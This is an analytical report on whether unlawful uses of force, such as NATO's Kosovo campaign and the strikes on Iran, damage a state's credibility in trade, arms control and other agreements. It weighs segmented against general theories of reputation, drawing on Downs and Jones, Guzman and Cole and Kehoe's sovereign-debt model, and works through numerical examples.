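# Whether Unlawful Uses of Force Damage a State's Credibility in Other Agreements

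## The question and the terms it needs

States make agreements about trade, weapons, human rights, fishing and many other subjects, and no authority above them can force them to keep their word. Scholars of international relations have long argued that reputation partly makes up for this, because other states are slower to accept promises from a government that has broken one. Almost every state has promised in the United Nations Charter not to attack others, and some attack anyway. Governments and scholars disagree about whether such an attack makes other states trust the attacker less on subjects unrelated to war.

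On 24 March 1999, NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop the expulsion of ethnic Albanians from Kosovo. The campaign lasted 78 days and the alliance held together despite strains, according to NATO's *Kosovo Air Campaign (March-June 1999)*. Two weeks into the bombing, arbitrators at the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the European Union's rules on banana imports were costing American firms $191.4 million a year. The United States prepared tariffs of 100 per cent on selected European goods. *Banana War Costs U.S., WTO Finds*, in the Los Angeles Times, described the two sides as still "comrades in arms" against Yugoslavia but on the edge of a trade war. The WTO authorized the retaliation on 19 April, while the bombing continued, as Raghavan reported in *US authorized to retaliate over EC banana regime*. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, note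 that Americans complained freely about European protectionism that year, but that this did little to hamper the allies' conduct of the war.

Governments sometimes talk as if an attack damages a state's credibility in every negotiation. After the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, said that American credibility had suffered "both as a country and as a participant in any international negotiations" (The Kathmandu Post, *China says US attack on Iran has damaged its credibility*, 2025). The word "any" extends his claim to talks on every subject, with every partner. The claim also suited China as a rival of the United States. One analyst quoted in Li's *How China stands to gain from US strikes on Iran* (2025) expected the strikes to earn Beijing diplomatic goodwill.

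The banana dispute does not refute Fu. The Europeans had broken a trade rule and cooperation in a war survived, whereas the question here is whether unlawful force damages a state's credibility in other agreements. The bombing of Yugoslavia was itself legally doubtful, but the allies were unlikely to hold it against one another because they were carrying it out together. The episode does show that a breach in one issue area (a subject on which states make agreements, such as trade, arms control or human rights) can leave another unaffected.

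The question is whether, after a state carries out a contested use of force, other governments think it is less likely to keep its agreements on other subjects. A contested use of force is a military attack or act of sabotage that many states or lawyers judge to breach the UN Charter, whatever the attacker claims. Spillover occurs when a state's conduct in one issue area makes other governments think it is less likely to keep its agreements in another.

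### The ban on force and the dispute over prevention

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits members from threatening or using force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of any state. The Charter allows two exceptions. First, Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Second, the Council may take military action under Article 42 if it has determined under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists and considers that sanctions and other peaceful measures would fail. Any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision.

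The UN Charter is a treaty, so a state that attacks another unlawfully also breaks a promise to every other member. A trading partner could therefore treat the attack as evidence about whether that state will keep its other agreements.

Most of the legal argument concerns timing. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose analysis Middle East Eye summarized, distinguishes three positions: a state may use force only after an attack has occurred, it may also use force to stop an imminent attack, or it may act against a threat it expects later. The third kind of force is called preventive, and Milanovic says most international lawyers find it legally untenable. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted action against an imminent attack but held that anyone with a good case for preventive action should take it to the Security Council. Kirgis (2004), in *International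 Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel*, read this as a rejection of the American strategy of 2002, which had promised action against emerging threats "before they are fully formed".

The attackers argue that a state watching an enemy build a nuclear weapon may not get a second chance to stop it, and that a veto can block the Council. Israel told the Council in June 2025 that it had struck Iran in the "last window of opportunity" to stop it from acquiring such weapons. A post from a military-law centre at West Point, the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, defended the strikes as a lawful response to an imminent attack. Few states support so wide a reading. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counted four governments that did, including Israel's. Terry Gill, a professor of military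 law, objected in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that this reading would make self-defence nearly the same as preventive war. Gill saw no public sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and negotiations were still going on when the bombing began.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, with close to nine hundred strikes in twelve hours that killed Iran's Supreme Leader. American officials again cited anticipatory self-defence. Opinio Juris' *The Best Available Self-Defense* (2026) replied that the UN Charter has never accommodated the preventive version of that doctrine. Secretary of State Marco Rubio claimed more specifically that Israel was about to attack, that Iran would then hit American forces, and that the United States moved first to limit the damage. Eliav Lieblich, in Just Security's *Double Preemption,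 Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, answered that a state cannot pre-empt the response to an attack it helped to plan. Israel appears to have held that its armed conflict with Iran had never ended.

In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen write that international lawyers broadly agreed the operation was illegal, while many states reacted mildly or even supportively. Belgium's foreign minister said that the operation did not comply with the norms but was "justified for global security". Spain and Italy rejected its legality outright. The gap between lawyers and states matters for a study of trust because governments decide whether to sign the next agreement, and they may learn little from a breach they excuse.

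The question now arises for AI because some strategists have proposed that states sabotage, or even bomb, a rival's most advanced AI projects before those projects produce a dangerous system. Such a strike would probably count as preventive force. The state that carried it out might later need the same rival and many onlookers to believe its promises in talks on limiting AI.

### Four responses that look alike

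Suppose that state A bombs a laboratory in state B, and a year later state C walks out of trade talks with A. C's exit does not by itself show that A has lost its reputation for reliability, because C may have had other reasons to leave. B's own reaction is a separate question.

B may retaliate with missiles or by suspending an agreement with A, and neither requires B to change its opinion of A's character. Downs and Jones put the penalties that an international organization imposes for breaking its rules in the same category. The American banana tariffs also belong there, because the WTO authorized the United States to impose them as the injured party. According to Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman likewise lists reputation as only one of three forces behind compliance, alongside retaliation and reciprocity.

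If C, which was not attacked, withholds cooperation on trade to punish A for its bombing or push it into changing course, C is imposing a linkage penalty. Downs and Jones cite the sanctions against South Africa in the last years of apartheid as an example of the same kind of coercion in an area where no treaty was at stake. States could stop trading with South Africa without believing that it would default on its contracts.

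Moral disapproval is also distinct from doubt about a state's reliability. C may think the bombing wicked, say so at the UN, and go on trading with A as before. Downs and Jones observe that lawyers use "reputation" for both a state's honour and its reliability, and that no one has produced a theory of how the two are connected. A state can have one without the other. *The limits of reputation on compliance* (Brewster 2009) uses an independent commission's description of NATO's bombing of Serbia as "illegal but legitimate" to show that a government may break the law while doing what many people think is right. It is also common for a state to keep every treaty it has signed but be poorly regarded for refusing to sign the important ones.

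The remaining response is a revised belief about A's reliability. C has seen A break a rule A had accepted, concludes that A is more likely to do so again, and becomes less willing to rely on A's word. In this report, only this response counts as reputational damage.

Downs and Jones offer a test for telling lost credibility apart from a linkage penalty. A government that doubts A will cut cooperation where A's next breach would hurt it most, while a government that wants to punish A will cut cooperation where doing so hurts A most. If C buys most of its fuel from A and doubts A, it will look for other suppliers, even if A can easily find other customers. If C wants to punish A, it might keep buying the fuel but close a port that A's navy needs. By this test, the American threats to oppose China's entry into the WTO over human rights were penalties, because Washington did not at the same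 time threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements, and most other states made no threat at all.

The test is a good one, but it will not settle every case. Two rivals with similar arsenals are vulnerable in the same area, so a government that suspends an arms treaty may be protecting itself, punishing the other side, or both. A cabinet may also have mixed motives. A government that doubts its partner can stay in the agreement and ask for more inspections, or ask the partner to meet its obligations first.

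The same loss of trust can also make one agreement not worth signing while leaving another worthwhile. Suppose a government gains B from an agreement if its partner complies and loses L if the partner cheats, and that it puts the probability of compliance at p. Signing is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(B + L). For a trade deal in which B and L are equal, the threshold is 0.5. For an arms limit in which the loss from being cheated is four times the gain from compliance, it is 0.8. Now suppose an attack lowers p from 0.9 to 0.75 for both. The trade deal is still worth signing but the arms limit no longer is, so an observer who looked only at trade would report no damage. Verification, meaning inspection and monitoring that let the parties check compliance without relying on trust, can repair some of this damage. If early detection halves the loss from being cheated on the arms limit,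 the threshold drops to about 0.67 and the agreement is worth signing again.

### Reputation, credibility and the observer

A state's reputation for compliance is what others believe, based on its past conduct, about how reliably it will keep its agreements. Guzman's definition, which Brewster quotes, similarly rests on using past responses to legal obligations to predict future ones. Scholars disagree about whether a state has one reputation covering all its agreements (a general reputation) or a separate one for each area, treaty or relationship (a segmented reputation). Downs and Jones take the second view. Credibility is narrower than reputation and means whether others believe a particular promise or threat. It depends partly on reputation, but also on the state's present interests and its means of carrying out what it says. A government with a poor record may still be credible when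 it promises something it plainly wants to do.

Reputation for resolve is what others believe, from past conduct, about a state's willingness to fight or carry out threats. It differs from reputation for compliance, and one air strike can raise the first while lowering the second, but officials tend to conflate them. When a few Haitian security men turned away American troops who were trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, an American policy maker lamented a blow to the country's "credibility", worried that the United States had looked weak. Fu Cong used the same word in 2025 about a country that had just dropped some of the largest bombs in its arsenal, but his complaint was that nobody could safely negotiate with it.

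Both matter in coercive bargaining. A state that demands an end to a weapons programme needs the other side to believe that refusal will bring an attack. It also needs the other side to believe an assurance, which is a promise not to attack a state that accepts the demand. Bombing may make the threat more credible but the assurance less so. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler (2020) criticize the field for focusing on resolve and neglecting other kinds of reputation. Findings about who backs down in a crisis therefore cannot simply be treated as findings about who keeps treaties. The law-review article *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that breaking international law can also mark a state as a security threat, a harm separate from any doubt about its value as a treaty partner.

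A state's reputation consists of what others believe about it, and those beliefs differ between observers. The victim has the most direct evidence, and Iran in 2025 could add that it was bombed while talks were under way, but its distrust is hard to separate from enmity. Rivals have reason to say that the attacker's word is worthless whether or not they believe it, while allies have reason to keep quiet. In March 2026 Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that this was no time to lecture partners and allies, and that Germany shared many of their goals. Onlookers with little at stake would be the best witnesses, but their speeches are poor evidence too. Shany and Cohen point out that some states which condemned the attack on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it happened. The agreements a government signs afterwards, and their terms, are a better guide to its beliefs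 than its ambassador's statements in the Security Council.

Observers also have to decide who or what is responsible for a breach. Brewster uses the example of the Bush administration's detainees at Guantanamo Bay. If other governments attribute the breach to that administration's policies, an election can undo most of the harm. If they attribute it to what American voters will tolerate, repair takes several elections. If they blame a constitutional system that gives the president wide discretion in wartime, a new president may be unable to repair the harm in the short term, however carefully the new administration keeps its own promises.

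## Why damage might stay within one issue area

Once governments have decided whom to blame for a breach, they still have to decide which of the offender's other promises to doubt. Political scientists such as Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin have held that a breach damages confidence in all of them. Downs and Jones think instead that a breach is evidence about only some of a state's agreements, and that other governments can tell which ones by asking why states break agreements.

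Downs and Jones begin by observing that states mostly keep their agreements, but less faithfully than they would if every breach put all their present and future agreements at risk. They also observe that the same state is often reliable under one agreement and unreliable under another. When they were writing, the United States had paid its NATO bills but was behind on its UN dues. Officials at each organization knew about the US record at the other, but they planned around the record that affected them rather than an average of the two.

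A state's compliance rates vary across its agreements. This counts against one possible defense of a single reputation, that compliance comes from national character and a promise broken anywhere therefore reveals what the state is like everywhere. Defenders might instead argue that states keep their word strategically, because a good reputation benefits them. Downs and Jones answer that a strategic state might well choose to be more reliable in some areas than in others. Other governments would notice, and the state would then have several reputations "whether it likes it or not". This answer assumes that compliance is uneven. If all governments punished any breach everywhere, a strategic state would have reason to comply everywhere, and a single reputation could sustain itself. The best evidence that governments don't do this is that states comply so unevenly.

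### Why states break agreements they value

The burden of keeping an agreement changes from year to year. Downs and Jones borrow a list of causes from the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes: vague treaty language, a government's limited capacity to do what it promised, and unforeseen social or economic changes. These causes affect some agreements much more than others. Policing the trade in endangered species is far harder for the United States than for Switzerland because of the United States' size and heavy border traffic. A mild recession might make a government late with its loan repayments but affect its compliance with a pesticide agreement quite differently.

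A state breaks an agreement when the burden of keeping it rises above what the agreement is worth. The wider the usual margin between the two, the larger the increase in burden needed to make the state break it. States therefore break their less valuable agreements more often. An increase large enough to make a state break a valuable agreement will also make it break any less valuable one with the same burden, but a smaller increase may make it break only the less valuable one.

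Governments could prevent such breaches by making the penalties so severe that no shock would justify one, for example by cancelling a treaty permanently at the first violation. Downs and Jones find few if any cases of states doing this. They argue that governments prefer modest penalties because each expects to need some leeway itself one day. Many members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the WTO, did not want strict enforcement because they knew that high unemployment would sometimes make a temporary tariff politically attractive. On this account, an occasional breach is a normal part of a good agreement, and a partner need not conclude from it that the offender is dishonest.

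According to the theory, a breach should lower other governments' estimate of a state's reliability only for agreements whose costs fluctuate for the same or similar reasons and which the state values no more than the one it broke. Damage tends to stay within an issue area because agreements on the same subject usually have similar costs. But two environmental treaties may differ so much that a breach of one is no guide to whether the state will keep the other, for instance if one needs a large inspectorate and the other needs almost nothing.

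Later research on resolve suggests that people do use a leader's behavior on one issue to predict behavior on another when both involve similar losses. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan dismissed 11,345 striking air traffic controllers, and his national security adviser called it "Reagan's first foreign policy decision". Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2023), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, asked survey respondents how firmly various leaders would stand in an international crisis, given what those leaders had done at home and abroad. Respondents expected more firmness from a leader who had violently suppressed protests, which, like war, involves loss of life. In the main experiment, suppressing protests raised expectations as much as having fought in an earlier crisis, though a second experiment found a smaller effect. These findings concern willingness to fight, so they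 cannot show how people judge a treaty partner.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the burden of keeping an agreement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a state keeps an agreement when it is worth more than the burden. Other governments will expect the state to break an agreement worth 50 half the time and one worth 95 only 5 per cent of the time. If the state breaks a third agreement, worth 70, the burden of keeping that agreement must have been above 70.

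If the other two pacts have the same cost as the broken one, the state is certain to break the one worth 50. It will break the one worth 95 only if the cost is above 95, and since the cost now lies between 70 and 100, the chance of that is 5/30, or about 17 per cent. If the pacts' costs are independent, the chances of the state breaking them remain 50 and 5 per cent.

The example fits the first condition exactly but the second only roughly. The chance of a breach of the more valuable pact has more than tripled, whereas Downs and Jones say that observers have no reason to revise their estimates for such agreements. Their second condition is an approximation, which becomes more accurate as the value of the other agreement increases. For a pact worth 99, the chance of a breach rises from 1 per cent to about 3, which most governments could ignore, but for a pact worth 75 it rises from 25 per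 cent to 83.

The calculation also assumes that the burden that led the state to break the first pact is still present when its other pacts come under strain. If that burden instead changes every year and everyone already knows its range, last year's breach doesn't help predict next year's conduct, and the damage ends when the burden eases. The damage lasts only if other governments had been unsure how heavy this state's burdens could get.

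Suppose they thought it equally likely that the costs ranged up to 100 or up to 200. The state would break the pact worth 70 with a probability of 30 per cent in the first case and 65 per cent in the second, so a breach raises the probability of the wider range from 50 to about 68 per cent. If the same range of costs applies to the other pacts, the chance that the state will break the pact worth 95 in some later year rises from about 29 to 38 per cent, while the chance for the pact worth 50 rises from about 63 to 67 per cent. Confidence falls more in the more valuable pact, which is the opposite of what the second condition implies. Other assumptions would give other figures, but the condition is clearly more reliable for predicting the effects of a passing shock than for predicting what governments learn about a state's lasting habits.

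For a breach to damage a state's credibility, other governments must also learn something new from it. If they already knew that the cost had reached 80, they would have expected the state to break the pact worth 70 and would learn nothing when it did. Guzman (2006) makes this point about breaches in general in *Reputation and International Law*.

### Visible interests and specialized ministries

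Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) discuss the theory in *World Out of Balance*, a book about whether anything outside the United States restrains its security policy. Both opposed the Bush administration's foreign policy, and they had set out to write a paper showing that its unilateralism would meet strong resistance abroad. They abandoned the paper when they could not make the theories support that conclusion. On reputation, they agree with Downs and Jones and add two arguments.

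The first reason is that governments can see which institutions a state values. Downs and Jones argue that a foreign government could notice that Washington complied better with the WTO than with the UN, and plan accordingly, without knowing why. Brooks and Wohlforth think everyone could see why. No policymaker in Washington believed that the United States could keep world trade open without the WTO, whereas many doubted that binding itself to the UN did much for American security. A government that watched the United States defy the UN therefore had no reason to expect it to defy the WTO.

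This is a good argument, but it is mainly about credibility and only partly about reputation. It explains why an American promise on trade could remain believable even if America's general reputation had suffered. That protection lasts only as long as the state has an interest in keeping its promise. It is also weakest for promises that go against the state's interests when it has to keep them, and a promise not to attack a disarmed enemy may be one of those.

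The second argument is that officials who specialize in one kind of agreement have little reason to respond to breaches of another. Brooks and Wohlforth cite a count of 37 international institutions in 1909, 132 in 1956 and 293 in 1990. As the number has grown, governments have assigned them to specialists. The Office of the United States Trade Representative, which negotiates American trade agreements, had more than two hundred staff when their book appeared. These officials were not responsible for monitoring other countries' compliance with arms treaties and had little time to do so. Even if they had learned of a breach, they would have been instructed to finish the trade deal, and an official who stalled it over an arms treaty would have risked trouble with political leaders.

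This argument seems right for an obscure breach of a fisheries rule, but it is much less convincing for a bombing campaign, which trade officials will see on the news. Presidents and prime ministers deal with wars and also decide whether to sign important trade agreements. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that leaders can tell trade negotiators to take a state's other conduct into account, but expect this to be rare. The division of labour also does little to limit the damage within security policy, where the same foreign and defence ministries often handle both the response to an attack and the next round of arms talks.

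The two arguments are in some tension, because one assumes that foreign officials understand a state's interests well and the other that they know little outside their own field. Both can be true of different officials, but ignorance does not necessarily confine the damage to one issue area. An official who has no time to study a state's record in detail may use a crude rule, such as distrusting any government that has recently broken a major treaty.

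### What the theory predicts about an attack

Downs and Jones wrote about treaties in general and did not apply their theory to unlawful attacks, but it is not hard to extend. A promise not to use force is hard to keep mainly when a government thinks it is dangerous to leave an enemy alone. The same fear makes it harder for the government to accept limits on its own missiles. It has little to do with the unemployment and industrial lobbying that lead governments to break trade agreements, and even less to do with the burdens of a fishing treaty. The theory therefore predicts that an attack will damage confidence in the attacker's arms control promises and its assurances to other adversaries, but will do little to its credibility on trade or fishing.

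The second condition also helps predict which governments will worry. Downs and Jones suppose that the policy maker who lamented the blow to American credibility at Port-au-Prince did not advise his superiors to call Germany to reassure it. German officials knew that Washington valued its commitment to them far more than its mission in Haiti. An ally of the attacker can reason the same way after an attack. Germany, for example, could conclude that the United States may have broken its promise to a hostile government but has much more to lose by breaking one to Germany. A small state that thinks Washington values it no more than the victim cannot reassure itself this way.

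This suggests that damage may stay within particular relationships as well as within issue areas. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* (2023) found something similar for treaty withdrawal, which hurt a state's later cooperation with the remaining members but not with outsiders. Among members, however, the damage could cross issue areas. Leaving a treaty is usually lawful, so the parallel with an unlawful attack is loose.

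A breach may even improve a state's credibility elsewhere. Brewster imagines a Green party winning power. Other governments might expect it to be less likely to comply with a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation, but more likely to comply with environmental treaties. They would be learning about its goals, and nothing about its respect for law in general. By the same reasoning, a state that bombs a foreign reactor might become more credible when it promises not to export nuclear technology, because it has shown how much it fears the spread of nuclear weapons.

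Downs and Jones themselves allow for some spillover from force to trade. They call some agreements "central", meaning that the shocks which affect them also affect compliance with many others. Trade agreements are central because a recession makes many kinds of promises harder to keep. Security agreements, they write, "also have a claim to centrality", since a major security shock is likely to affect trade and human rights agreements too. They expect breaches of environmental and human rights treaties to have narrower effects. They admit, however, that little is known about how closely the costs of different agreements move together.

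The earlier example shows how large this spillover might be. Suppose a state attacks another, breaking a promise worth 70 to it, and trading partners see a 30 per cent chance that the same shock will also determine the cost of keeping its trade agreements. For a trade agreement worth 95, the chance of a breach rises from 5 per cent to 8.5 per cent. For one worth 50, it rises from 50 to 65 per cent. The first change would deter very few partners. The second might matter, but an agreement that a state breaks half the time was already an unreliable basis for trade. Spillover of this kind should appear first in marginal agreements, so a researcher who looks only at major trade treaties could miss it.

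In the centrality argument, security affects trade through the shock of war, which may strain the budget, for example, or lead the government to restrict exports. A lawful war of the same size would do this too. A state defending itself against invasion might well break trade agreements even though it had not violated the UN Charter, and its partners would be right to rely on those agreements less. But a single illegal air strike might put no strain on trade. So if trade partners become wary after a large unlawful war, that alone does not show that they are reacting to its illegality.

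### Why the theory favours powerful states

The value of a relationship determines how much other governments learn when a state breaks an agreement with a partner. Downs and Jones apply this to agreements whose benefits a state can deny to individual partners, such as trade deals and alliances. Relationships with large states are usually worth the most. Breaking an agreement with a small partner therefore reveals very little, but breaking one with a large partner reveals that the state found compliance very burdensome, which gives all its lesser partners reason to worry.

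Suppose again that a state faces the same cost, somewhere from 0 to 100, in all its agreements. If a great power breaks a pact worth 20 to it, the chance that it will break one worth 95 rises only from 5 per cent to about 6. If a small state breaks a pact worth 95 with its main protector, it is certain to break every agreement it values less. Downs and Jones find it disconcerting that reputation gives most protection to the states that need it least. An attack on a weak and isolated country should therefore damage the attacker's credibility less than an equally unlawful attack on an important partner.

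This conclusion is less secure for the UN Charter. In public-goods agreements, such as those on climate change, a breach harms every member and cannot be aimed at one. Downs and Jones say that the victim's size then hardly matters, and that the damage depends on how much the offender values the agreement as a whole. The ban on force resembles both kinds of agreement, because an attack directly harms one country but, if unpunished, also makes the rule a little less useful to everyone. A great power can attack a minor enemy with little damage to its reputation if governments see the ban as a set of promises to particular states. If they see it as one promise to all, the same attack shows how little the great power values the whole rule, and large countries can learn from how it treats small ones.

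Small states also do worse when they break agreements themselves, and Downs and Jones expect the reputational penalties to be quite large. In a later chapter, *Reputation, compliance and development*, Downs and Jones (2004) note that developing states generally have poorer compliance records than developed ones. These records may get worse before they get better, because treaties are multiplying faster than the states' economies are improving. Observers therefore tend to think that reputation hurts such states more often than it helps them.

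Great powers also benefit because other governments can rarely risk acting on their doubts. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that the United States usually has more to offer its partners than they have to offer it, and that it is well placed to retaliate. Three days after Yemen voted against the first Gulf War at the UN, Washington cut all its aid to the country. An American diplomat reportedly told Yemen's envoy that it would be "the most expensive 'no' vote you ever cast". Brooks and Wohlforth warn that a smaller state with the same record might find it much harder to get cooperation.

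This makes American cases hard to interpret. The more a government stands to gain from an agreement, the less reliable its partner has to be. If the gain from compliance is four times the loss from being cheated, a 20 per cent chance of compliance is enough. A state with a huge market can therefore lose a great deal of credibility before anyone refuses to trade with it. Both segmented reputation and dependence on that market would produce continued trade. Researchers can distinguish them only by examining the terms of new agreements or cases involving attackers with less to offer.

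Some agreements need every state to take part. Brewster observes that members of a climate treaty would only hurt themselves by excluding a large polluter that had broken it, and that the same is true of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state's continued membership in such a treaty is therefore poor evidence that the other members trust that state.

### What governments would have to know

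Downs and Jones concede that their model is "very information intensive". It requires a government to track how reliably each partner keeps each agreement, estimate how much the partner values it, and judge which costs the agreements have in common. They admit that real governments may not make such fine distinctions. Brooks and Wohlforth treat these limits as a reason to expect segmentation by issue area, because officials who know only their own field will judge a state only by its record there. Theory alone cannot show which officials rely on the record in their own field and which respond to news of a state's conduct elsewhere, because that depends on how people behave.

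The theory is also hard to test. Brewster complains that Guzman's account of reputation fits almost any outcome. One could use it to argue that the American steel tariffs of 2002 did great harm to the country's reputation, or hardly any. Segmentation has the same problem as long as nobody measures which costs agreements share, because its defenders can attribute any spillover to shared costs and any lack of spillover to separate ones. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to specify beforehand which costs are shared. It would count against the theory if a state bombed a distant enemy and its partners in a fishing agreement then demanded stricter inspections, even though the cost of keeping to its quotas had not changed.

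The theory itself makes an exception for states without a record. Downs and Jones compare two teenagers who claim to be expert programmers and then fail to build a website. A neighbour who has known one of them since childhood, and has always found him reliable, concludes that he is bad at programming but still trusts him to look after the house. If the other has only just moved in, the neighbour may decide that he is untrustworthy in general. New states, and states whose new governments break sharply with the past, are in the same position as the second teenager. Other governments tend to test them with minor agreements first. In trade, they can soon build separate records because there are many occasions to comply. Alliances call for action much less often, so in security a newcomer may be stuck with one reputation for years. A revolutionary government that attacks a neighbour in its first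 months could therefore damage its credibility on every subject.

Brooks and Wohlforth accept that a state's reputation probably matters more when governments create or revise an institution than when they maintain one, because new rules have no history of compliance. They argue that the United States still managed to create new security arrangements after 2003. But governments negotiating a first treaty on a subject have to judge each other by conduct under other agreements. They can give most weight to the agreements that seem to impose the most similar burdens, which for a treaty limiting a technology with military uses would include arms control agreements and the ban on force.

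## Why damage might spread to other agreements

The older view is that breaking a promise damages a state's credibility on every subject. The best-known version is in Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a book about how states cooperate without a world government. Keohane argued that international rules survive partly because governments fear retaliation and want to keep a good reputation. A reputation that covered only one subject would do little to sustain those rules. As Brewster points out, a government that violates a human rights treaty and loses trust only on human rights can still expect invitations to join trade and security agreements. It may even keep receiving invitations to human rights agreements, since governments with the worst records still do.

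That gives defenders of international law a reason to hope that reputation is general, but no evidence that it is. Guzman doesn't think the law depends on a general reputation. If America's reputation on trade depended only on its conduct on trade, each decision about a trade rule would matter more than if unrelated decisions also counted. Separate reputations would therefore strengthen compliance in the areas a state cares about and weaken it in the rest. But Guzman offers complete separation only as an illustration and calls it implausible.

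Lisa Martin applied the general view to the leading power. A dominant state finds it especially hard to make believable promises because nobody can force it to keep them. It can reduce this difficulty by accepting multilateral rules that limit its freedom and then visibly keeping to them. John Ikenberry, whom *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* quotes, similarly credits the stability of the order after 1945 more to American "strategic restraint" than to domination. If they are right, a leading power that breaks a major rule damages the belief that it accepts any limits, and every agreement it has signed depends on that belief.

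Downs and Jones, by contrast, expect powerful states to suffer the least damage. Both views can be right if partners lose confidence in a dominant state but depend on it too much to act on their doubts.

Guzman takes a middle position in *How International Law Works* (2008), the book Brewster was reviewing. He compares a violation to a stone dropped in a lake. The damage is "greatest at the point of impact" and fades with distance, but some of it reaches unrelated subjects. He argues that states differ in how much they value future cooperation. A government that gives up some future cooperation for an immediate gain has shown that it is impatient, and an impatient government is a worse partner on any subject. Brewster used the Green party example to reply to this argument.

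Preventive force is another problem for Guzman's reason. A government that bombs a laboratory to stop a weapon it expects in five years is thinking about the future. Its attack shows that it values future security more than future cooperation, which a trading partner may already have known.

### A model from sovereign debt

Economists faced the same problem in explaining why governments repay foreign loans. The usual answer was that a government that defaults can't borrow again. In 1989 Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed that this threat doesn't deter default if the government can still save abroad at the market rate of return. It can deposit the money it owes in a foreign bank and pay for later projects from those savings.

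Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, answer that reputation can support lending if a default also destroys trust outside the loan market. They call a reputation "partial" if it covers one kind of dealing and "general" if it covers all kinds. These terms correspond to the segmented and general reputations discussed above.

Cole and Kehoe's model has two types of government. A normal government cares only about what it can consume, while an honest one also suffers a large loss whenever it breaks a contract of any kind. Outsiders cannot tell which type they face. The government borrows from foreign bankers for an investment project. It also relies on workers, or on investors such as an oil company, who must commit effort or money before they know whether it will keep its promise. Since an honest government never breaks a contract, a single default shows everyone that the government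 is normal. Reasoning backwards from the final period, Cole and Kehoe show that nobody will then lend to it or work for it, so a normal government must either keep both promises or break both.

Spillover alone is not enough to make it pay. If the second relationship is just another loan of the same kind, the government can default on both at once, and it doubles its gains along with its losses. The second relationship has to yield a steady benefit that is worth more than the one-off gain from default. Cole and Kehoe's condition is

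ρ < (βA − ω)N × (1 − β^j)/(1 − β)

where ρ is the repayment that a defaulter would keep, β is today's value of one unit received next period, and N is the number of workers, each of whom produces A and must receive ω. The number j counts the periods left before the final stretch in which a normal government would start to cheat its workers. Suppose β is 0.9, so that ρ is about 1.11, and (βA − ω)N is 0.2. With seven periods left the right-hand side is about 1.04 and the government defaults. With eight it is about 1.14 and the government repays. Outsiders don't need much faith in the government for this to work. Cole and Kehoe's result survives even as the suspected chance of honesty shrinks towards zero, provided that the relationship lasts long enough.

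They also sketch a version in which the second relationship is a mutual defence pact. A government that wants its ally's help in a future war will repay its lenders, because a default would show the ally what type of government it is. By the same logic, breaking a security promise should deter lenders. This version is therefore the nearest formal counterpart to the claim that unlawful force damages a state's credibility on trade.

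Cole and Kehoe's spillover result depends on their assumption that the honest type dislikes breaking contracts as such. They acknowledge that other kinds of uncertainty about a government would produce no spillover, although the presence of one thoroughly honest type is enough to support lending. Suppose outsiders believed that some governments are scrupulous about debts and others about the UN Charter, and that the two traits are unrelated. A banker would then learn nothing from an illegal air strike about whether a government will repay. The model derives the consequences of a general trait of honesty, but does not establish whether governments have one or believe that others do.

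Cole and Kehoe's own example is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited foreign debt payments to 10 per cent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, even though paying creditors less reduced the government's need to seize anything else. Two years later García drew up a plan to nationalize the banks and insurance companies. Investors had apparently been right to fear further seizures, but their inference was fairly narrow. Bankers, oil companies and depositors all risked losing property to the same government, which needed cash, so Downs and Jones would also have expected the damage to spread among them. Distinguishing the theories would require an example of a state that broke a quite different kind of promise, such as the promise not to attack, and then lost its investors.

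Bulow and Rogoff had suggested another way that a default could affect relations beyond debt, through a linkage penalty in which it sets off a costly trade war. Cole and Kehoe object that reputation plays no part in this explanation and that nothing in particular ties the tariffs to the debt.

### What one violation reveals

An honest government in Cole and Kehoe's model never breaks a contract, so one breach proves that a government is not honest. Real governments that usually keep their word sometimes break it, so observers can't treat one breach as proof. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much a breach should change their beliefs.

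Suppose observers think that 70 per cent of states are reliable and keep their obligations 95 per cent of the time, while 30 per cent are opportunists and keep them 60 per cent of the time. They would expect an unfamiliar state to comply 84.5 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such states, 3.5 reliable states (5 per cent of 70) and 12 opportunists (40 per cent of 30) would be expected to violate a given obligation. If a state commits a violation, the chance that it is reliable therefore falls from 70 per cent to 3.5/15.5, or about 23 per cent. If states are as reliable or opportunistic in one area as in another, its expected compliance in other areas falls to about 68 per cent, below the 80 per cent required for the arms limit in the first section.

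The result depends mostly on the condition "if the same trait governs". Suppose observers think there is only a 40 per cent chance that a state's respect for the ban on force and its respect for some other treaty come from the same source. Expected compliance with the other treaty then falls to about 78 per cent. If they think the chance is 10 per cent, it falls only to about 83 per cent. These figures illustrate Guzman's ripples, with distance measured by how doubtful the connection is.

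The size of the loss also depends on what observers believed before, and a government with a bad reputation loses little more credibility by attacking a neighbour. If observers already thought a state was probably an opportunist, with only a 10 per cent chance of being reliable, their estimate of the chance that it would keep another agreement would fall from 63.5 per cent to about 60.

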